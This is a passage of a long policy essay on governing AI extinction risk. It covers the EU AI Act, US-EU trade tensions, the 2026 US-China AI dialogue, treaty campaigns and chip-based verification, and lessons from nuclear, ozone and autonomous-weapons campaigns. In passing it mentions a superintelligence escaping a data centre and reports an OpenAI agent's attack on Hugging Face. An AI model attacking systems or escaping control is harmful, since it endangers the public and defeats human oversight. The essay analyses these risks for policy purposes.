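But companies can easily offer a model in some countries and not in others. In 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its dispute there was mainly about privacy law, but a company could do the same to avoid a safety rule. That would be a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent extinction. Keeping a faulty medical device out of Europe protects European patients, but a superintelligence that escaped from a data centre in Nevada would endanger Europeans even if it had never been offered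 in Europe.

Other governments have copied parts of early AI laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category for high-impact uses, as the EU's law does. It also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Its maximum fine is only about $20,000. Canada tried to pass a broad AI law, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended.

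AI-risk groups have helped American states copy one another's rules, but abroad their influence is harder to separate from the companies' own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, and both the EU's code and SB 53 later turned a version of that promise into a legal duty. Legislators agreed more easily because the companies had already accepted the basic idea.

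### Would one world body be better than many?

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to compare a central international organisation for AI with a patchwork of separate ones. A central body would have more political power and would save effort, since a poor country with few diplomats can follow one negotiation more easily than ten. It could also stop countries from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them.

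However, central bodies are slow, and a badly designed one is hard to fix. They also have to balance strict rules against wide membership, because strict rules discourage countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept may achieve little. Choosing between forums can also help. In 1997, a group of countries banned anti-personnel landmines by taking negotiations out of a UN forum where other countries were blocking them.

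Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a central body's design details would matter most, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none. They expected the patchwork to last for now. We can't tell from historical comparisons how much weight each consideration deserves for AI, and the answer probably depends on the rule. A patchwork is good enough for incident reports, since California's reports are still useful if Japan requires none. It is a poor fit for the ban on superintelligence that some groups demand. That ban would be especially hard to coordinate because it would have to be strict and also include every country able to build superintelligence.

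### What are the United States and the EU fighting about?

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

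Extinction risk didn't cause this split, because the declaration hardly dealt with it. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity partly for that reason. The United States, Britain, the EU and China had all signed the earlier Bletchley declaration, which focused much more on the campaigners' fears. That declaration wasn't binding, and the United States had a different president then, but it is some evidence that governments can agree on catastrophic risk when they agree on little else.

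American pressure on the EU grew during 2025. In February Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he thought unfair. In August he also threatened to limit chip exports to those countries. In December his government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States over the EU's law on online content.

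The EU's four best-known penalties against American technology companies that year all concerned competition or online platforms:

- Apple: €500 million, over rules for its app store
- Meta: €200 million, over making users pay to avoid targeted advertising
- Google: €2.95 billion, over its advertising business
- X: €120 million, over misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency

They totaled €3.77 billion, and none was about the safety of an AI model. The United States would very likely have had this dispute even if no AI-risk group had existed.

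The code of practice for general-purpose models is the main exception. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose it. But the companies objected least to the chapter on safety and security, which AI-risk groups care about most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

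The EU has also delayed parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices would wait until August 2028. American pressure may have contributed, but the technical standards also weren't ready, and more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The proposal kept the safety duties for the most capable models.

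Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about those models, test them, restrict their sale and impose fines. If it used these powers against an American company for failing to prevent loss of control, a rule that AI-risk groups helped to shape could start a trade dispute. Until that happens, those groups deserve little of the blame for the quarrel between Washington and Brussels.

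### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought Washington would also learn from the talks how advanced and how vulnerable China's AI was. Officials held the first talks in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

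Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at the White House, Xi publicly called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

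The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the US and China and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI, and a few days later he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with it, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). So the two governments had not agreed to talks about the far more capable AI that campaigners want to ban. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and China's called it an AI dialogue.

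The channel could be useful if an AI system attacked computers in both countries and each government suspected the other. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

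Some Chinese commentators wanted much firmer arrangements. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. It said they should then agree on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to do so. It also called for more countries to take part.

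The White House wanted to keep its AI talks with China narrow. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

At home, Trump relied on September's voluntary accord with six AI companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he presented it as a response to public concern while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety. Because the accord isn't law, it doesn't conflict with any other country's rules, but it also gives China no assurance that American companies will be careful.

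### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no separate session of the US-China AI dialogue appears to have been announced by early December. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due in November. Abiri thought the round should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

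Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a more definite result from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would extend a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called only for AI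 to remain under human control in general. Without a shared text, the two governments could later disagree about what they promised.

The competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the United States announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent told reporters that staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

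### Did campaigners bring the two governments together?

The evidence that the campaigns brought the governments together is weak. The September announcement followed weeks of public calls for regulation, but the governments had already agreed in May to talk, so Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace can't have started the process. They may have made it harder for Trump to leave the September summit without an announcement on AI.

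Incidents gave officials their own, stronger reason to act. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, two months after OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face. Governments can want warning of such incidents even if they don't fear that AI will cause human extinction.

Unofficial contacts between scientists are a more plausible route for the campaigners' ideas. Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for "red lines", or limits on dangerous AI. 玉渊谭天 interviewed people involved in unofficial talks and thought the chance of cooperation had recently improved. It also interviewed the Californian state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could begin to build trust with China if Washington moved too slowly. None of this shows that the contacts changed a government's decision,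 but they give officials shared terms to use when they decide to talk.

Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination with the United States to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua. His request weakens the common American argument that China would never accept limits, but it doesn't prove that China would, because a government that expects to be behind has an interest in slowing whichever country is ahead.

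### The campaigns for a treaty

ControlAI's campaigns have led to a bill in Britain that lacks government support and to parliamentary hearings in Canada. A ban on superintelligence by either country alone could not do much. Their more realistic role would be to propose a treaty and recruit other countries, as middle-sized powers have done on other subjects.

The largest effort at the United Nations began in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures and scientists, including ten Nobel Prize winners, called for a treaty on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The French think tank CeSIA helped organise the effort. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on a treaty.

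The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue, neither of which has binding authority. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A campaign that fills UN meetings with sympathetic countries could therefore isolate the United States, where most frontier models come from, without changing US policy.

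Druzin and colleagues propose another way to bring countries together, arguing that international law already requires states to act. Under the precautionary principle, a state shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. Human rights law also requires states to protect life. If both duties apply to AI, every government must regulate the risk of extinction even though nobody knows how large it is.

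A treaty campaign could use this argument, but it is unlikely to persuade the most important governments. Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and no court could force the United States or China to follow it. Druzin also shares the campaigners' concern and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

### What about countries that stay outside?

A ban that covers only some countries could make the world less safe, because if careful countries stop, a careless one may build the first superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence causes a catastrophe 5% of the time if a careful country builds it and 20% of the time if a careless one does. Suppose also that without a ban, somebody is certain to build it, and the careful country has an 80% chance of being first.

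No ban: (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 8%

Now suppose the careful country stops. The result depends on whether the careless one can succeed alone.

30% chance that it succeeds: 0.3 × 20% = 6%

60% chance that it succeeds: 0.6 × 20% = 12%

The ban helps in the first case and does harm in the second. The break-even point is 40%. The example leaves out what a rival might do with a superintelligence that stayed under control, which would also worry a government. Someone who thinks, as MIRI does, that even careful developers would almost certainly cause a catastrophe would favour the ban in nearly every case.

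Supporters of a treaty reply that outsiders couldn't get far without advanced chips, which only a few countries can supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs them. If those countries joined a ban, they could refuse to sell to anyone outside it.

Cutting off chip supplies would work against most countries but not reliably against China, which is building its own chip industry. Bessent believes China is "probably many years behind", though he had an incentive to think so because he was defending his government's export limits. Those limits also give China a stronger reason to stop depending on foreign chips, and the more it succeeds, the less a later threat to cut off supply would matter. A ban that is meant to last therefore has to include China.

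Members would also need to check on one another. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might do this without reading every line of a developer's code. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the log was accurate. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

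The last step is the weakest, because millions of chips are already in use and training methods keep improving. MIRI's draft treaty tries to address this with very low limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them fit in two ordinary servers. Under the draft, members could act, with force as a last resort, against a non-member country that tried to build superintelligence.

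Such low limits would make cheating harder, but inspectors would need access to universities, small businesses and military sites as well as the largest data centres. The United States and China have not yet publicly agreed on which AI incidents they would report to each other, a much smaller step than letting in each other's inspectors.

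## What did campaigns on nuclear weapons, ozone and autonomous weapons achieve?

Campaigners helped end most open-air nuclear testing and phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. They have achieved much less in thirteen years of work on autonomous weapons. In both successful cases, the governments and companies that gave something up could still get most of what they wanted in another way. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cannot yet offer an alternative that governments and companies accept.

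### How much can past campaigns tell us?

People are more likely to remember campaigns that won. Suppose 100 campaigns try to restrict a technology and 10 succeed. If historians write about 8 of the winners and 9 of the 90 losers, about half of the campaigns they cover succeeded, compared with 10% of all the campaigns.

Actual success rate: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Success rate in the history books: 8 ÷ (8 + 9) = 47%

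A reader of those books would think campaigning works nearly five times as often as it does. The same bias affects any list of features that successful campaigns share, because the failed campaigns that were forgotten may have had those features too.

Judgments of a campaign's success can also change over time. The American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals looked like a failure in 1984 but looked better in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

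AI also differs from the older technologies in ways that mostly make it harder to restrict. Nuclear weapons had no commercial market, and ozone-damaging chemicals were a small part of their makers' business, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for nearly all their revenue. Scientists could measure fallout in milk and ozone over Antarctica, but they have no similar way to measure the risk of extinction from AI, and the catastrophe would come too late to persuade anyone. However, training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make, and this helps campaigners.

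### The campaign against nuclear testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. About 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against the bomb, and India's prime minister called for a halt to tests. The main American group, SANE, started in 1957, and the main British group, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, started in 1958.

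These groups wanted an end to all nuclear tests as a step towards disarmament, but they talked a lot about health. The explosions released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis collected thousands of baby teeth and found more strontium-90 in those of children born after the big tests began.

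The physicist Edward Teller and many American military leaders replied that new weapons needed testing and that the Soviet Union would cheat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests at the end of 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Talks on a complete ban then stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1963, nine years after the Bikini test, the three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

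Fallout dropped sharply after the treaty, although France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to advance disarmament. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The movement also shrank, because the treaty had removed the danger that most worried its supporters.

Government records suggest that public opinion contributed to this. The historian Lawrence Wittner searched archives in several countries while writing *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, his three-volume history of the movement. He found that leaders repeatedly discussed public opinion when making decisions about testing. President Eisenhower, for example, told advisers who opposed a halt that world opinion was more powerful than the new bombs. Wittner is a peace activist, but these are the officials' own records. McGeorge Bundy, President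 Kennedy's national security adviser, also credited worldwide concern about fallout.

The evidence that campaigners mattered is fairly strong, though sceptics point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both men also hoped a treaty would make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. These motives explain the timing better than the protests, which had been going on for years. But the leaders could have agreed on many things, and fallout is the most likely reason they chose to limit testing. Norman Cousins, a co-founder of SANE, also carried messages between them and then helped organise public support while the Senate considered the treaty.

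### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this demand without technical knowledge of weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, roughly a thousand times as many as joined the largest march for an AI pause. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze supported it.

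Congress was less enthusiastic about a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed an amended version by 278 to 149 in May 1983. That resolution was not binding, and the Senate voted down its own version. In 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against a Democrat who supported the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted one.

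The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the movement still pushed Reagan into talks. He describes three ways protest can do this: it can make a president fear losing votes, help members of Congress who want to withhold money for weapons until the president negotiates, and supply arguments to officials who already favour talks. The dates fit his argument. Reagan took office in January 1981 in no hurry to discuss long-range missiles, and he proposed talks on them in May 1982, a month before the New York rally. Congress later limited one of his new missiles, the MX, to 50 of the 100 he wanted.

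Protest probably brought the talks forward, but the change of leader in Moscow did more to produce the important disarmament treaties. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks at the end of 1983, and the treaties came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, and Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the Freeze. By the time they signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987, the movement had lost most of its momentum. Wittner argues that Gorbachev took some of his ideas from Western activists and scientists. That is plausible, but a Soviet leader with different ideas could have ignored the same people.

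### Did the Freeze weaken the West's position?

Reagan's officials said a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with no reason to bargain. Their best example was Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed new missiles and NATO planned to respond with its own at the end of 1983. If Soviet leaders expected Western protesters to stop the NATO missiles, they could wait instead of offering anything.

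This may have happened between 1981 and 1983. But NATO governments deployed the missiles despite enormous protests, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted much the same deal that Moscow had refused in 1981, with neither side keeping such missiles. People who credit Western firmness for the deal see the outcome as proof that the protesters were wrong. It also means that the protesters did not stop the West from getting what it wanted, so at worst they delayed it.

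A more serious possibility is that the nuclear freeze movement encouraged Reagan to pursue missile defence. In March 1983, while the House was considering the freeze, he announced a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Some historians think he did so partly to win back the moral argument from the movement. His refusal to limit the plan blocked a far larger disarmament deal at a summit in Iceland in 1986. However, he had been interested in missile defence for years, so he might have announced the plan anyway.

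Reagan suggested that foreign agents were manipulating the nuclear freeze protesters, much as Trump now says that opposition to AI pleases China. The FBI found that Soviet agents had tried to influence the freeze movement but did not control it.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

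Within months an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked regulators to ban CFCs in spray cans. Shoppers switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants, and by one estimate cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half before any federal rule took effect. The United States banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced their own bans. There is strong evidence that campaigning worked for this first step.

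Progress then stopped for several years. People could replace spray deodorant with a roll-on, but refrigerators and foam had no such easy substitute. In 1980 the companies that made and used CFCs formed a lobby against further limits. In 1984 the same environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate the remaining uses. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American manufacturers now faced the risk of limits that would bind them but not their European and Japanese competitors, and in September 1986 their lobby backed international limits.

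A year later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later stopped buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. Each new member left the outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it.

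Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040, and over Antarctica about 25 years later.

### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, but it then spent a decade resisting regulation. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes because they would cost several times as much, and no customer would pay the difference while CFCs were legal.

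James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont changed sides because it expected to profit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, the original patents had expired and margins were thin. Substitutes would be harder to make and easier to patent, which suited a company with DuPont's research budget, and a rule against CFCs would create a market for these substitutes. If they are right, DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, although the rule it supported protected nearly everybody.

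DuPont's behaviour in 1988 doesn't fit this account very well. On 4 March, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. If the company had been counting on a phase-out, it probably wouldn't have argued against one three weeks earlier.

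Profit probably made international rules acceptable to DuPont once it expected some kind of rule. It expected one mainly because of the science, and the environmentalists' lawsuit added a deadline. Campaigners can therefore change what is in a company's interest without changing what its managers believe. The ozone treaty worked even though DuPont's support for it was partly self-interested, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 may be.

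### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, though Lawfare notes that people still argue about what counts. Seven organisations agreed in October 2012 to campaign against them. The Stop Killer Robots coalition recalls in *Our first year of campaigning* that no government had expressed any concern about the subject at the time. The coalition launched in April 2013, demanding a ban before anyone used such weapons. That November, 117 countries agreed to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

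Few campaigns have reached the international agenda as quickly as the one against autonomous weapons, and governments widely credit it with putting the subject there. Getting a result has been much harder because decisions in Geneva require consensus, so one country can block them. Stop Killer Robots' *2018 Activity Report* (2021) names Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea as the countries that kept rejecting negotiations. Russia had campaigners removed from informal sessions in 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*.

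The campaign had broad support elsewhere. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons. From 2024, the Netherlands led work in Geneva on a draft text, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries had accepted it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

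Two months later the convention's 128 members met to decide what to do with it. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that diplomats compromised on 21 November, agreeing to develop rules within two years and leave open whether they would be legally binding. A diplomat at the meeting said that a binding protocol "at least" remained possible.

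The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on autonomous weapons since 2015, calls the result an "empty agreement" in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urges countries to take the issue to another forum. Governments had signed a binding treaty on CFCs thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, while the campaign on autonomous weapons has won only permission to write a text in the same length of time.

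### What did armies deploy meanwhile?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say operators had programmed only a rough destination and AI chose the final target. In unencrypted data from similar drones that had failed to explode, they found software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that both sides had previously used AI only to hit targets a person had picked, and that nobody had previously documented civilian deaths from a fully AI-controlled drone.

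Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian methods, but the recovered software is good evidence. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone ran on a small Nvidia computer, which the company doesn't sell in Russia but is available through resale. A ban on such parts would be hard to enforce because they have many civilian uses.

Most drones in the war still partly depend on people. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. The war explains the move toward full autonomy well enough, even if the campaign contributed nothing to it. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that finds its own target doesn't need that link.

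### Should the campaigners have left Geneva?

After one failed conference in 1996, the landmine campaigners left the Geneva talks with a group of friendly governments led by Canada, and they got a treaty the next year. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaign against cluster bombs also left after a single failure, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years. The article attributes the long stay partly to the pandemic, which disrupted meetings.

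But leaving might not have worked as well for autonomous weapons. Canada had offered to lead separate talks on landmines, but by 2020 no influential government had done the same for autonomous weapons. Landmine campaigners could also show photographs of people who had lost legs, and anyone could recognise a landmine. Autonomy comes from software, so two drones may look identical even if only one chooses its own targets, and a wound doesn't show which one caused it. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but also made the danger sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call a ban premature.

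The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use of and trade in mines, even among some countries that stayed out, though Russia, China and the United States never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons. A ban on superintelligence without the United States or China would have the same weakness.

### What did the successes have in common?

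| Campaign | Demand | Time taken | Main opponents | Result | Evidence that campaigners mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | End all tests | 9 years | Military leaders and weapons scientists | Binding ban, except underground | Fairly strong |
| Nuclear Freeze | Both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying weapons | 7 years to the first major treaty | Reagan administration | No freeze; later cuts in arsenals | Moderate for the talks, weak for the treaties |
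| Ozone | Ban CFCs, at first in spray cans | 4 years to the US aerosol ban, 13 to the treaty | Chemical companies, until 1986 | Binding; near-complete phase-out | Strong for aerosols, moderate for the treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban them before use | 13 years so far | Russia, the United States, Israel | Talks on rules that may not bind | Strong for starting talks, none yet for restraint |

The nuclear test ban let militaries keep testing underground, and the ozone treaty let chemical companies sell other chemicals. By contrast, an army that gives up autonomous weapons has no equally good way to keep its weapons working when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

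Visible harm also helped in both cases, but it may not be essential. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to permanently blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. There were few victims, and the public campaign was modest. But armies saw little military value in such lasers, and the ban let them keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. This suggests that public alarm matters less than how much the powerful have to give up, although a handful of cases can't prove it.

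Compliance was also fairly easy to check. Aircraft could collect radioactive dust from a nuclear test thousands of kilometres away, and only a few dozen factories made CFCs. Both treaties did some good before every country joined, because each test or tonne of CFCs that a country gave up reduced the damage. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, or about $65 for every dollar spent, even if no other country made cuts.

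Transparency laws for frontier models meet most of these conditions, since they cost companies little and don't need every country to join. A ban on superintelligence meets few of them. Its supporters can offer specialised AI as a possible substitute, but they would have to convince governments and companies that it is good enough, and explain why a country should stop if its rivals might not.

Events can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. The Cuban missile crisis helped make the test ban possible. With the war in Ukraine, campaigners against autonomous weapons could point to a present danger, which they had lacked for years, but armies also saw why they might want these weapons.

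## When did campaigns against a technology have unwanted results?

Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops won much of what they asked for, but with some results their own supporters would not have wanted. Germany closed its reactors while still burning coal, and the extra air pollution has probably killed thousands of people. European opposition to GM crops led to a long trade dispute and helped delay a rice meant for malnourished children. The campaigners caused only part of this, since American reactors were getting more expensive before most of the protests, and the rice had technical problems for years.

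### Why did American reactors become so expensive?

American opponents of nuclear power fought it in court, at licensing hearings and on building sites. In 1971 a group opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that required the industry's regulator to examine each plant's environmental effects properly. The regulator then issued hardly any licences for over a year while it rewrote its rules. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. On Long Island, a company spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

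Delay alone can make a reactor much more expensive, because the builder pays interest for years before it has any electricity to sell. If a hypothetical company had borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest and protesters held up its plant for four years, the delay would add at least $800 million in interest.

$2 billion × 1.1⁴ = $2.9 billion

New safety rules also forced companies to redo finished work. The biggest changes followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, its figures show that American reactors that were halfway through construction when the accident happened cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones, excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

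Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the study leaves out interest and uses data selectively. But including interest would make the delayed reactors look even more expensive, so leaving it out doesn't weaken this comparison.

An accident prompted those rules, so they are not evidence of how much the campaigners added to costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) provides better evidence. It found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If high wages had been the reason, coal plants should have cost more too. This suggests that local opposition raised costs, though those states may have differed in other ways.

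The nuclear industry also had problems that had little to do with protest. Plant costs rose by 15–20% in the year to March 1968, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, three years before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so power companies needed fewer new plants of any kind. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. The campaigners probably made a struggling industry's position worse, but many of the reactors would have failed anyway.

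China is the main evidence that nuclear power doesn't have to become so expensive. It has 58 reactors and approved about ten a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*. But outsiders can't easily check Chinese costs, and Chinese citizens have far less freedom to protest or sue.

Some of the extra American spending probably made reactors safer. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that the industry's safety culture began with protesters, who had to learn each plant's specific faults to oppose it credibly.

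### Who else used the fear of nuclear power?

In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that construction of nuclear plants then slowed sharply, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress after the accident. Members who received more of it became more likely to vote against nuclear power, which had not been true before Chernobyl. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Coal and oil interests were the bootleggers in Yandle's terms, and the people who sincerely feared radiation were the Baptists.

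Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but they warn readers not to take the number literally. They couldn't measure how many accidents the slowdown prevented. They also found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that older reactors had more accidents. Fear of nuclear power may therefore have left some countries with more dangerous reactors as well as dirtier air. But the paper is preliminary, and it measures the effect of Chernobyl, not of the anti-nuclear movement.

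### How did Germany come to close its reactors?

The movement's influence is much clearer in Germany. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the power company eventually abandoned the project. Opposition to nuclear power was one of the founding causes of the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998. Over the next two years the government banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones.

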